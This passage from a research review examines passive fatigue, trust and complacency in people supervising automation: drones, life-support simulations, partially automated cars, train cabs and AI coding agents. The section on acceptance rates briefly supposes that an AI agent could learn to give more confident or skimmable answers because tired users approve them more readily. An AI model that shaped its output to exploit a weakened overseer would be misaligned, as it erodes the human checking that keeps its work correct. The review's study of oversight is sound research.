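Falling acceptance doesn't mean the students were checking more. The table shows four ways of handling a recommendation on whether to authorize a strike, and the share of advice a person would accept under each. A person who judges by the picture alone is assumed to be right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the adviser is right.

| What the person does | Checks the advice? | Accepts, if advice is 86.7% reliable | Accepts, if advice is 60% reliable |
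|---|---|---|---|
| Compares every recommendation with the picture and makes no errors | Yes | 87% | 60% |
| Accepts everything without looking | No | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the advice and judges the picture alone | No | 72% | 56% |
| Guesses | No | 50% | 50% |

If a careful supervisor of the reliable adviser stops checking, they could end up accepting all of its advice or only half. The fall in acceptance is therefore evidence against one version of the loop, in which tired people increasingly let the machine decide. It does not show whether tired people check less, because ignoring the adviser or guessing would also lower acceptance.

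The researchers also recorded neglect, the share of pictures that students never opened before they disappeared. This comes closer to measuring checking, because a student can't check the advice about a picture without opening it. Neglect rose after the first 45 minutes, and more engaged students neglected fewer of the diamond pictures. In the second drone experiment, Matthews found that less engaged people neglected more pictures on both tasks, with correlations of −.41 and −.31. These results suggest that k is above zero, at least for the most basic kind of checking. But they are correlations, so people may also have felt less engaged because they knew they were ignoring the pictures.

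The effect of neglect on reliance depends on what the machine does when nobody responds. The drone adviser needed the student's consent, so when a student ignored a picture, nothing happened and the student had accepted no advice. A self-driving car continues unless the driver intervenes, so a driver who neglects it lets all its decisions stand and relies on it completely. The same loss of interest could therefore lower reliance in the drone simulation and raise it in a car.

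Acceptance will be just as hard to interpret when people supervise AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A falling rate could mean that people had stopped checking, that the agent was making fewer mistakes, or that people had learned to give it clearer instructions. Inserting known errors into the agent's work and counting how many of them people catch would better separate these explanations. The paper also suggests looking for changes in the agent's style as its user tires, such as more confident or more skimmable answers. If an agent learned that tired users approve such answers more readily, its behavior would become part of the loop, and the model above would need a third equation to describe it.

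### Whether less checking lowers engagement

The drone experiment also provides some indirect evidence about m, the effect of checking on engagement. The researchers randomly assigned students to a reliable adviser, which was wrong 13 percent of the time, or an unreliable one, which was wrong 40 percent of the time. Students with the unreliable adviser had much more reason to check, so if checking keeps people engaged, they should have lost less engagement.

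Engagement did not differ significantly between the two groups. Students with the unreliable adviser rated their workload somewhat higher (39.7 versus 32.3), so they probably worked harder, and they became more worried during the session. With groups of 67 and 64 people, the experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If reliable advice had reduced checking by one standard deviation, an m of 0.6 would have produced a difference in engagement of roughly that size or slightly more.

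This makes a large m less likely, but nobody measured how much either group checked. The students with the unreliable adviser may have stopped consulting it instead of checking it more closely. Working with a bad adviser could also have discouraged them, which might have cancelled out any benefit from having more to do.

The students' engagement fell at least as much as that of people who had sat in Saxby's automated car, even though the students had to confirm or change every recommendation and do several smaller jobs, such as answering questions in a chat window and clicking on warning lights. Having something to do every 30 seconds was evidently not enough to keep them interested for two hours. If required checking is just another routine job, adding more of it may not help much either.

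### Checking more after a night without sleep

An experiment in Berlin measured checking directly, though the tiredness came from lack of sleep instead of monotony. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis were hidden until a student clicked on them, so the computer recorded which ones each student looked at. Every student did one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake.

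The students checked more when they were tired. At night they looked at 97 percent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92 percent during the day, and they took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. At the end of the aided part of the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day accepted it, compared with only one of the 16 who saw it at night.

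In the model's terms, k was negative. The researchers had thought that sleepy students might save effort by checking less, but the students seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated. Compensating took more effort, by their own account, and slowed their responses to a less important side task. Extra checking could therefore be tiring itself. If tired people check more and checking tires them further, k and m are both negative, and their product is positive. The loop would then make people increasingly exhausted and increasingly careful in their checking, which is the reverse of complacency.

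This result may not apply to passive fatigue. People who have been awake all night know they are tired, but Matthews and Desmond suggested that people tired by a task may not notice that their performance is getting worse. The students also had faults to deal with every few minutes, two side tasks, and explicit warnings to verify the aid's diagnoses. A driver on an empty highway gets far fewer reminders to compensate for fatigue.

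*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tracked both fatigue and trust in 36 active-duty military personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects in four sessions, the last starting at 7 a.m. on the second day. In three of the sessions, an imperfect automatic system highlighted possible targets.

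People trusted the system less the longer they stayed awake. They found about 79 percent of the targets whether rested or tired, but their rate of false alarms, which included accepting wrong cues, fell from 82 percent when they were rested to 73 percent in both night sessions. As in the drone experiment, people did not rely on the automation more when they were tired.

It is less clear whether they checked the system more. The average session with cues shortened from 103 minutes to 73, so people spent less time on the images while rejecting more of the wrong cues. The tired sessions always came last, so people may have become more efficient with practice. They had also seen more of the system's mistakes by then, which could explain the loss of trust.

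Smith and colleagues asked people how sleepy they were before and after every session. More than an hour of searching left almost all of the ratings unchanged, but people became sleepier in the hours between sessions. The experiment therefore tested the effects of staying awake and provides little evidence about fatigue from the task itself. A DSSQ before and after each session might have shown whether people were losing interest.

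### Trust without fatigue

People may also check reliable automation less because they have learned that it works. This is the second of Bainbridge's two reasons why monitoring fails, and it does not require fatigue. Over a long, uneventful session, trust and fatigue should both increase, so a decline in checking could come from either.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for the others.

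After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Engagement can also fall within 20 minutes, so the timing alone doesn't rule out fatigue. But people who monitored the system with no other tasks caught failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or not.

In this experiment, people became complacent when they were busy, which is the reverse of what passive fatigue should cause. People who only watch an automated system have less to do than people who are also flying the aircraft, so they should disengage more and miss more failures. The short sessions may have protected the people who only watched.

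Trust alone doesn't explain the result either, because the constant group included people whose automation was always poor and who had little reason to trust it. Perhaps the constant group had settled on a fixed routine for how often to look, while people with changing automation had to keep reconsidering.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency as a result of manual tasks competing with an automated task for people's attention. Pilots who stop watching a reliable gauge usually see no consequences, whereas they see the aircraft drift at once if they stop steering. People therefore give their attention to the tasks that visibly need it, and the automated task gets what is left. The review found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

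On the attention account, automation that relieves an overloaded person should leave more attention for checking. On the passive fatigue hypothesis, automation should leave less if demand is already low. An automated car on an empty road is therefore a good place to compare the two explanations, because the driver has no manual tasks competing for attention. But drivers in Eddine and colleagues' simulator still found distractions by looking at billboards, and others might reach for a phone or daydream. If these count as competing tasks, the attention account also predicts less checking on an empty road, which makes the explanations harder to tell apart.

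Trust can also produce a feedback loop without any fatigue. A supervisor who checks half of a machine's output will notice only about half of its hidden errors, and may conclude that it is twice as reliable as it is. That seems to justify checking less, so the supervisor notices even fewer errors. This loop occurs only with errors that stay hidden unless someone looks for them. The failure is obvious when a car drifts onto the shoulder, but a wrong figure in a long report may go unnoticed for months.

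One result of the Berlin experiment looks like learned trust. During the day, the seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less over the preceding two hours. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, they looked at only 62 percent of the necessary readings, while the other nine students looked at all of them. The students' average sleepiness stayed low and steady during the day, so growing sleepiness is an unlikely cause. Nobody measured their engagement, so they could still have been losing interest.

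People who use AI agents describe something similar. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had examined a system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Participants adjusted their oversight to their confidence in the AI, the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task. Some had decided to check less, while others noticed only afterward that they had been checking less. Interest is part of task engagement, so trust and disengagement may both have reduced checking, but interviews can't show how much each contributed.

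### What rest and failure should do

Researchers can separate the effects of fatigue and trust by giving people a rest or letting them see the machine fail. People learn nothing new about the machine during a rest, so it should restore checking if they check less because they are tired, but not if they check less because they trust the machine. In that case, seeing the machine fail should make them check more, however tired they are.

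In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested how an automated aid's failures affect people's checking. In the study, 24 people ran a process control simulation with an aid that raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some people saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. The people who saw misses later monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they accepted wrong ones as often as the others did.

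This pattern suggests a change in trust, because greater general alertness should have improved both kinds of checking. People apparently learned that the alarms were unreliable without changing their opinion of the diagnoses. But the failures came during training, when people were presumably fresh, so the experiment doesn't show whether a failure would have the same effect on someone who had been supervising for an hour.

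A failure in the middle of a long session could also make people more alert. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". The discovery may have lowered the person's trust, restored their attention, or both. To separate these effects, researchers could surprise some people with an interesting event unrelated to the machine's reliability, such as an unexpected message. If that also restored checking, the failure may have worked by making people more alert.

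In another useful test, researchers could tell some supervisors after an hour that they were now working with a different system that had no track record, while keeping everything else the same. The table shows what each explanation predicts for someone whose checking has declined.

| Change after an hour of supervision | If fatigue reduced checking | If trust reduced checking |
|---|---|---|
| A rest, with no news about the machine | Checking recovers | Checking stays low |
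| The machine visibly fails | Checking stays low, or recovers briefly | Checking recovers, mainly for the function that failed |
| An interesting event unrelated to the machine | Checking may recover briefly | Checking stays low |
| An unfamiliar machine takes over | Checking stays low, apart from any novelty effect | Checking recovers |

Both explanations may be partly right, so the best experiment would combine rest and failure. A quarter of the participants would rest, a quarter would see the automation fail, a quarter would do both, and a quarter would do neither. Researchers would record checking before and after, using hidden readings like those in Berlin, and measure engagement at the same points. If fatigue and trust act separately, people who did both should recover by about the sum of the effects of rest alone and failure alone.

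This would not establish the full loop, because it tests only why checking falls. To estimate m, researchers could have three groups supervise the same machine for the same time with its readings hidden. The first group could open the readings at will, the second would have to open them every minute, and the third could open them at most once every 10 minutes. If engagement fell most in the third group and least in the second, that would show that less checking lowers engagement. If the second group ended up the most tired, that would show that checking adds to fatigue and that checking less gives supervisors some rest.

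## What measurements on real roads show

Most experiments on passive fatigue took place in simulators, where a driver who stops watching the road can't get hurt. Road studies were scarce in 2021, when McWilliams and Ward tabulated 20 papers on attention in automated cars. Only two used data from real roads, with 22 and 10 drivers. The table also lists Saxby's second experiment twice, as a 2008 conference paper and as the full account from 2013, so the simulator evidence is slightly thinner than the table suggests.

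More road studies have appeared since then. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, found 41 papers from 2010 to May 2024 that compared manual driving with partial automation (Level 2), and 19 of these were road studies. The two reviews used different criteria, so their counts aren't directly comparable. The road studies had conflicting results on whether automation makes driving less demanding, more demanding or neither.

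### Seventy-one drivers in Utah

Much of the evidence for no difference comes from the University of Utah. For *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) recruited 71 people aged 21 to 64 who had never used partial automation. Each drove up to four production cars, made by Cadillac, Nissan, Tesla and Volvo. Each visit included four drives of about 20 minutes, one manual and one automated on each of two interstates, with a short break after each drive. A researcher sat in the passenger seat.

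During the drives, a small motor taped to the driver's upper arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch against the steering wheel each time they felt it. Researchers use this detection-response task (DRT) to estimate how much spare attention a driver has. A driver who is busy with the road should respond more slowly and miss more vibrations.

A drowsy or bored driver should also respond slowly, so the DRT can't distinguish a driver with too much to do from one with too little. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020) note this limitation in *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, a report on the same 71 drivers. Heart rate can help, because it should rise when a driver has too much to do and fall when a driver has too little.

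Lohani and colleagues found no significant difference between manual and automated driving in heart rate, heart rate variability, or reaction time on the detection response task (DRT). Averaged over the cars and age groups, people responded in 479 milliseconds in manual driving and 493 in automated driving, about 3 percent slower (p = .10). Partial eta squared, calculated from the test statistics, was about .008 for reaction time, .005 for heart rate variability, and less than .001 for heart rate.

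The researchers also compared a statistical model that included automation with one that left it out. The data favored the model without automation by a factor of at least 2,500, which they call extreme evidence for no difference. But the fuller model also let the effect of automation vary with the driver's age and the car, and this kind of comparison penalizes every added term. For the average effect of automation alone, a common approximation is

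odds in favor of no difference ≈ √n × e^(−F/2),

where n is the number of measurements (about 400 here) and F is the test statistic. This gives odds of about 20 to 1 for heart rate, 8 to 1 for its variability and 5 to 1 for reaction time. The evidence still favors no difference, but much less overwhelmingly.

Another weakness of the heart results is that the automation was apparently already on during the baseline, the first two minutes of each drive. The researchers subtracted each driver's average over those two minutes from the average over the remaining 18. If switching the automation on had relaxed people immediately, the subtraction would have removed most of the effect.

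Amy McDonnell and colleagues analyzed EEG recordings from 71 drivers in the same project. According to Vasta and Biondi, manual and automated driving did not differ in theta power, a sign of mental effort, or in alpha power, which falls when people are visually engaged.

Other analyses of these drivers led to different conclusions. Strayer and colleagues report that when the automation was on, people responded to the vibrations more slowly, missed more of them, and had lower alpha power. They call the differences statistically significant but small, accounting for at most 2.7 percent of the variance. They conclude that the drivers paid slightly more attention to the road with automation, which is the opposite of what passive fatigue predicts. The drivers also found automated driving more exciting and felt more nervous during it.

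A 2023 paper by Biondi and colleagues, which Vasta and Biondi include in their review, fits passive fatigue better. It seems to cover the same drivers as Lohani and colleagues' study, since it also has 71 participants, 25 of them women. Reaction times with and without automation didn't differ overall, but they slowed more quickly over time with automation. Lohani and colleagues had left time out of their models because it explained no significant variation. The evidence that these drivers became less attentive during their drives therefore seems to depend on how researchers analyze the data.

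### After six weeks of commuting

People may watch a technology closely while it is new to them. *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of practice. The 30 drivers, aged 18 to 55, had no experience with Level 2 automation and commuted by highway for at least 40 minutes a day. They drove both manually and with the automation on, accompanied by a researcher, then took the car home for six to eight weeks and repeated the drives. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole project, which also included cameras in the cars and regular surveys.

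Overall, the drivers responded to the vibrations more slowly with automation than without it. After weeks of practice, their responses got faster in automated driving but not in manual driving. In its summary of the project, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) interprets the faster responses as a sign that people paid less attention to driving, at least on the simpler of the two highways. The EEG measures showed no such change.

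The change in reaction times supports the idea that novelty keeps people attentive. Fatigue is a poor explanation, because tired drivers should respond more slowly. These drivers seem to have relaxed once they were used to the car, which left them more attention for the vibrations. General practice at the task is also unlikely to explain the change, because it should have made them faster in manual driving too. A relaxed driver may still miss a hazard, but rest wouldn't solve that problem.

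Between the two sessions, people drove to work without a researcher. Strayer and colleagues found that the drivers used the automation more than 70 percent of the time, and less often when driving was demanding. On video, they fidgeted and looked tired about as often with automation as without it. As the weeks passed, the car warned them more often and they did more things unrelated to driving, but this second increase also occurred in manual driving.

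In the surveys, people said they became more comfortable letting their minds wander with the automation on. The beginners in Lohani and colleagues' experiment had tended to disagree that the automation let them daydream. Drivers may lose interest in the road without showing any sign of it on video.

### Road studies that found a difference

In 2018, Biondi and colleagues reported that Tesla drivers had lower arousal when using automation. The study had 22 participants and 60 minutes of driving, according to McWilliams and Ward. People responded to vibrations in a detection response task (DRT) more slowly with automation than without it, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated session. Their heart rates were also lower with automation. Together, these results suggest underload, since extra work should have raised their heart rates.

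Lohani, Cooper and Strayer worked on both the 2018 study and the 2021 Utah paper, so the conflict is not simply between laboratories with different methods or expectations. The 2018 study was much smaller, and chance may therefore have played a larger part in its results, but it also kept people driving for longer.

In a 2019 study by Jork Stapel and colleagues, as summarized by Vasta and Biondi, 16 drivers responded to the DRT more slowly with automation but rated their workload lower. Their heart rate didn't differ. The paper's title says that automation reduces perceived workload while monitoring causes a higher cognitive load than manual driving. On this reading, the responses were slow because watching the car took attention without the drivers noticing. Only drivers who already had experience with automation felt that it reduced their workload.

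Figalová and colleagues compared partial with conditional automation (Level 3) on a test track in Stuttgart. Their 23 participants, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before, spent 17 minutes on a two-kilometer loop in each of three conditions. They drove manually in one, constantly supervised the automated car in another, and in the third were told that the car would alert them in advance if they needed to take over.

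At Level 3, people reported workload 0.69 standard deviations lower than in manual driving and sleepiness 0.41 higher. Their alpha power was 0.41 standard deviations higher and their theta power 0.25 lower. Level 2 did not differ significantly from manual driving on any of these measures.

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of monitoring, because the car did the driving at both levels and mainly the instructions differed. Having to supervise raised people's workload by 0.54 standard deviations relative to Level 3. It did not make them significantly sleepier, and sleepiness reliably increased only when they didn't have to supervise. But seventeen minutes is short, and the researchers didn't use the DSSQ, so the supervisors may have lost interest in ways these measures didn't detect.

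Vasta and Biondi report that 30 people had smaller brain responses to unusual sounds during partially automated (Level 2) driving on the road than during manual driving, although they rated the workload about the same. Solís-Marcos and colleagues had found the same kind of change in a simulator. The smaller responses may mean that supervising the car took up people's attention, or that they were paying less attention to everything.

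The table compares the main results. "Lower" and "slower" mean relative to manual driving.

| Study | Drivers | Driving time | Result with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohani and colleagues, 2021 | 71 beginners | 20 minutes per drive | No clear difference in heart measures or DRT |
| McDonnell and colleagues, first EEG study | 71 beginners | 20 minutes per drive | No clear difference in EEG |
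| McDonnell and colleagues, practice study | 30, before and after practice | About 18 minutes per drive | Slower DRT, no clear difference in EEG |
| Biondi and colleagues, 2018 | 22 | 60 minutes | Slower DRT, lower heart rate |
| Stapel and colleagues, 2019 | 16 | 180 minutes in total | Slower DRT, lower perceived workload |
| Figalová and colleagues, Level 2 | 23 beginners | 17 minutes per ride | No clear difference |
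| Figalová and colleagues, Level 3 | Same 23 | 17 minutes per ride | Lower workload, more sleepiness |

### Workload, gaze and phones across many studies

Vasta and Biondi combined road and simulator studies in a meta-analysis. For workload, they had 47 effects from 26 samples, half of them on roads. On average, manual driving was 0.04 standard deviations more demanding than automated driving, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. The results of road and simulator studies didn't differ significantly.

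The near-zero average may combine effects in opposite directions. On behavioral measures, nearly all of them reaction times on the detection response task (DRT), automated driving appeared slightly more demanding than manual driving, by 0.13 standard deviations. People rated it as less demanding, by 0.23 standard deviations, but that difference was not statistically significant. Physiological measures showed almost no difference. In their meta-analysis, Vasta and Biondi count a slow DRT response as a sign of high workload, but they warn that low workload can also cause it.

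Vasta and Biondi's finding also rests on fewer independent drivers than it seems to. Their table of 19 road studies lists the Utah papers on heart rate, EEG and changes in reaction time as three studies, though they seem to share the same 71 people. The table omits Biondi's 2018 experiment, which gave some of the clearest evidence of lower arousal. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the workload results. They suspect that some studies with no significant difference were never published, which would strengthen the case for a small or absent effect.

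The results for gaze are much clearer. With automation, people looked less at the road and more at other things, by 0.51 standard deviations. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in this result and no significant difference between roads and simulators. Activities such as texting or using the radio increased by 0.28 standard deviations overall. The increase was large in the simulator studies (0.76) but small and not significant on roads (0.11).

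In a 2024 on-road study of 30 people, Biondi and Jajo found that automation had no effect on the speed or accuracy of drivers' responses in the detection response task (DRT), but drivers spent more time looking away from the road and took longer glances at the touchscreen. The DRT signal was a vibration on the arm, which a person can feel just as well while looking at a screen, so drivers can look away more without any measurable change in workload.

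### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The Utah drives may have been too short. They lasted 20 minutes, about as long as each leg of a 40-minute round trip to work, with breaks between them. Biondi's drivers reacted even more slowly in the second half of a longer session, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from their simulator experiment that reactions slow after 40 minutes of monotonous automated driving. But Solís-Marcos and colleagues found weaker brain responses in five-minute drives, and Level 3 automation made people sleepier within 17 minutes on the test track. Short drives can explain why fatigue didn't build up, but not why the Utah drivers showed no immediate drop in attention, if automation usually causes one.

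The novelty explanation has better support. Practice changed how people responded in automated driving, and in Stapel's study only experienced users found automation less demanding. Studies of phone use and distraction also support it. In a study of ten drivers by Reagan and colleagues, which Vasta and Biondi include, people handled their phones more with automation in the second part of a four-week period but not in the first. Strayer and colleagues cite research in which people who borrowed a car for a month stayed attentive, while owners did more distracting things when the automation was on. But the owners had chosen to buy the technology, so they may have differed from the borrowers from the start. Beginners on the test track also got sleepy at Level 3 despite the novelty.

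The danger on real roads could keep drivers more attentive than they are in simulators. If so, automation should have weaker effects on roads. Vasta and Biondi found weaker effects on roads for phone use and similar activities, though only three of those samples came from simulators. They didn't find this difference for workload or gaze. Danger may discourage drivers from picking up a phone but not make them watch the road much more closely.

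A researcher in the passenger seat could have a similar effect. Lohani and colleagues point out that the researcher was present in both manual and automated drives. Still, company might help most when a driver has little to do, and so hide a difference that would appear if the driver were alone. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety adds in its summary of the 2020 report that drivers couldn't use their phones or do anything else distracting.

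The commuting study is the best check on this, because people drove for weeks, recorded only by a camera. They still looked no more tired with automation than without it. But they chose when to use it, and drowsy drivers may have switched it off to stay awake. An observer's presence also doesn't prevent every effect, since Vasta and Biondi report that experimenters rode along in the other road studies of workload, including Stapel's.

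The level of automation explains some of the conflict with simulator research. Saxby's participants only had to watch for a symbol to change, and Vogelpohl's didn't have to monitor the car constantly, so both had less to do than a Level 2 driver in traffic. The test-track results support this, because only Level 3 differed from manual driving. But the level of automation doesn't explain why the road studies disagree with each other, since Biondi's and Stapel's drivers also used Level 2.

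The measurements may have been too crude to detect fatigue. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, checked how consistent each measure was across four occasions in the same 71 drivers. On a scale from 0 to 1, alpha power scored .96 during automated driving, heart rate .80 and DRT reaction time .69. These are respectable figures, but they show that drivers kept roughly the same rank from one occasion to the next, which can happen even if a measure doesn't respond to fatigue.

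The measures were also largely unrelated to one another. Between drivers, alpha power and heart rate correlated at only .03 during automated driving. Lohani and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of mental demand. If so, researchers can infer little about the other measures from the lack of a difference in one, and they can't assume that any of them tracks task engagement. The study didn't examine how long people have to drive before fatigue affects the measurements.

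Still, EEG can detect a difference between manual and automated driving. Scanlon and colleagues found one in a simulator, and Figalová and colleagues found one at Level 3 on the test track. The lack of a difference in Utah is therefore reasonable evidence that those drivers weren't in the same state as the people in these two experiments.

Beginners on short drives with a researcher beside them are probably the least likely people to disengage. Drivers were no longer beginners in the practice study's measured drives or in the commutes, and the commuters also had no researcher beside them. Neither study was designed to test experienced drivers who had been alone on a highway for two hours, when passive fatigue should be easiest to find.

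### What the null results rule out

Lohani and colleagues found no statistically significant change in reaction time, but their figures still limit how large the effect could be. The 95 percent confidence interval they imply is roughly −3 to 30 milliseconds, and a car at 75 miles an hour travels one meter in 30 milliseconds. Automation is therefore unlikely to slow beginners' responses to a vibration by more than about 6 percent on average during a short drive.

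The braking delay in Saxby's simulator was 160 milliseconds. If braking and responding to a vibration slowed by the same amount, the Utah results would rule out a delay that large for drivers like those tested in Utah. But to brake for a van, a driver has to see it, recognize the danger and move a foot to the pedal, and any of these steps could take longer without affecting the response to a vibration.

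Researchers can't safely test whether low engagement is linked to late detection by making a van pull out in front of someone on a highway. McWilliams and Ward note that staged emergencies are suitable only for simulators. The road studies of workload therefore provide little evidence of this link. Similar workload also doesn't establish similar engagement, since a person can work equally hard at two tasks and find one much duller.

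Averages can also hide brief lapses. Suppose a driver's attention lapses 2 percent of the time in manual driving and 5 percent of the time with automation, and that each response during a lapse comes 500 milliseconds late. With automation, the driver is two and a half times as likely to be inattentive when a van pulls out, but the average reaction time rises by only 15 milliseconds (3 percent of 500). Lohani and colleagues measured a difference in reaction time of about that size and couldn't distinguish it from zero.

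## Supervisors of trains, drones and AI agents

Unlike the road studies, railway studies have tested experienced people who supervise a machine for two hours at a stretch, though only in simulators. Railways also have a job much like Level 2 driving, as Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center explains in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation* (2022). The industry numbers its grades of automation (GoA) from 1 to 4. At GoA1, the driver controls the train's speed. At GoA2, the train controls its own speed, and the driver stays in the cab to watch the instruments and the track. At GoA3, the cab is empty but an attendant rides on the train, and at GoA4 there are no staff on board.

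### Train drivers in and out of the cab

*Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) measured fatigue in 26 train drivers during a two-hour simulator study of manual and automated driving. Fatigue rose significantly over time. That rise alone doesn't show that automation caused the fatigue, since long manual drives tire people too.

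*Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019) describes a later experiment that compared grades of automation. In it, 32 professional train drivers did two hours of simulated work, each at only one grade. Those at the high grade worked in a control center, where they monitored automated trains remotely and drove them by hand when the system requested it during a disruption. All the drivers rated their sleepiness before and after the work on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX.

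People at the intermediate grade of automation ended up more tired than people at the high grade, even though their workload was lower. This is what we would expect from underload, and it shows that more automation doesn't always mean more fatigue. But on the test track in Stuttgart, the higher level of automation made people sleepier. The difference is probably that a Level 3 driver on an empty loop had almost nothing to do, whereas the train operators had disruptions to deal with.

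Brandenburger (2021), in *Remote Control of Automation*, a dissertation based on several simulator studies with professional drivers, attributes the effect to monotony. Intermediate automation combined with increasing monotony had bad effects on workload, fatigue and the handling of failures, while the more varied remote job had good ones. But driving from a cab and working in a control center differ in many ways besides monotony, so the experiments compare two jobs more than they isolate the effect of monitoring. The 2019 experiment measured sleepiness, which doesn't show whether the drivers in the cab had lost interest in the track.

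Researchers have only begun to look for this kind of fatigue on real trains. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to 14 professional drivers in a simulator and to six others on a closed railway line in Saxony. Each person drove for 15 minutes, did an hour of memory tests, and drove for another 15 minutes. In the tests, they heard a series of three-digit numbers and had to enter either the latest number or one from up to three places earlier.

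Bosch and colleagues were mainly interested in passive fatigue, but they tired people with an hour of hard mental work rather than with monitoring. The real trains also had no automatic speed control, so their drivers were working at GoA1. The study can help researchers choose sensors, but it provides little evidence about whether supervising a train is tiring.

After the memory tests, average sleepiness was higher in the simulator (5.5, up from 3.2) and on the real line (3.3, up from 2.2). Heart rate variability rose and breathing slowed in both places, as the researchers had expected. EEG and blink duration did not change as expected. People also sounded the horn for trackside targets faster on the second drive than on the first, possibly because they had got better at spotting them.

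None of these differences was statistically significant. Those on the real line could not have been, because with six people the smallest p value the researchers' test can produce is 2 ÷ 2⁶, or about .03, which is too large after correcting for even two comparisons. The study also had no group that skipped the memory tests, so heart rate and breathing could have changed because people got used to the equipment over the two hours.

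### Four hours with very little to do

Drone operation may be the job that best fits the definition of passive fatigue. MIT News describes shifts of up to 12 hours, which operators spend mostly watching and waiting while automated systems keep the aircraft running.

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, reproduced a third of such a shift. People supervised several simulated drones for four hours while algorithms scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly. The system needed input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, or 8 to 24 times in the session. By comparison, the students in the two-hour drone experiment by Wohleber and colleagues had about two jobs a minute.

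People were distracted for almost half of the four hours, and they became less able to stay focused on the task. But their reaction times to events in the simulation "generally decreased". If that means they responded faster, it is the opposite of what the passive fatigue hypothesis predicts, although practice could have hidden an effect of fatigue.

Some distracted people also did very well. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 percent below the best. This person periodically turned back to the drones, and so gave the automation just enough assistance when help was needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

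These results don't show that distraction is harmless. Participants were distracted almost half the time on average, so the best performers may still have been less distracted than the rest. But someone who can return to the task whenever it needs attention seems more bored than exhausted. The strategy suits work in which the system generates events for people to respond to, whereas a driver who looks up at regular intervals can still miss a van that pulls out between two glances.

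Drone work can also produce a conventional vigilance decrement. Wohleber et al. (2019) cite a 2005 experiment by Gunn and colleagues that found one in a simulation of unmanned aircraft. As with cars, whether a decrement appears probably depends on how subtle the signals are.

### The argument that oversight wears people out

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing software, with little human direction. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

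In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that relying heavily on agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more plans, commands and results than anyone can read, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent also does the work that would have kept their skills fresh, so they become worse at judging its work as it takes on more.

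Their position paper presents no new data, and its evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. For the loss of skill, they cite an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and an EEG experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Neither study involved supervising an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu provide more direct evidence from software developers who do supervise agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. But they may have done this since they began using agents, so the shortcuts don't show that using agents made them worse at oversight.

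The evidence for approval fatigue is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an Anthropic article about its own product, an anonymous website, the working paper *AI agent traps*, and the four-hour drone experiment. Participants in that experiment had to act only every 10 to 30 minutes, so any inattention came from having too little to do, whereas approval fatigue comes from having to respond too often.

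The argument also combines fatigue, which builds up within a session and should lift with rest, with skill loss, which happens over months and which a night's sleep won't reverse. Passive fatigue could explain only the changes within a session, so we can't use evidence that doctors lose skills over months to judge whether an hour with an agent tires people.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorize, and that following a long plan as it unfolds is much harder. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. These are good reasons to expect that adapting will be difficult, but they don't show that people get worse with practice, which their main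 claim requires.

### Watching, approving and reviewing
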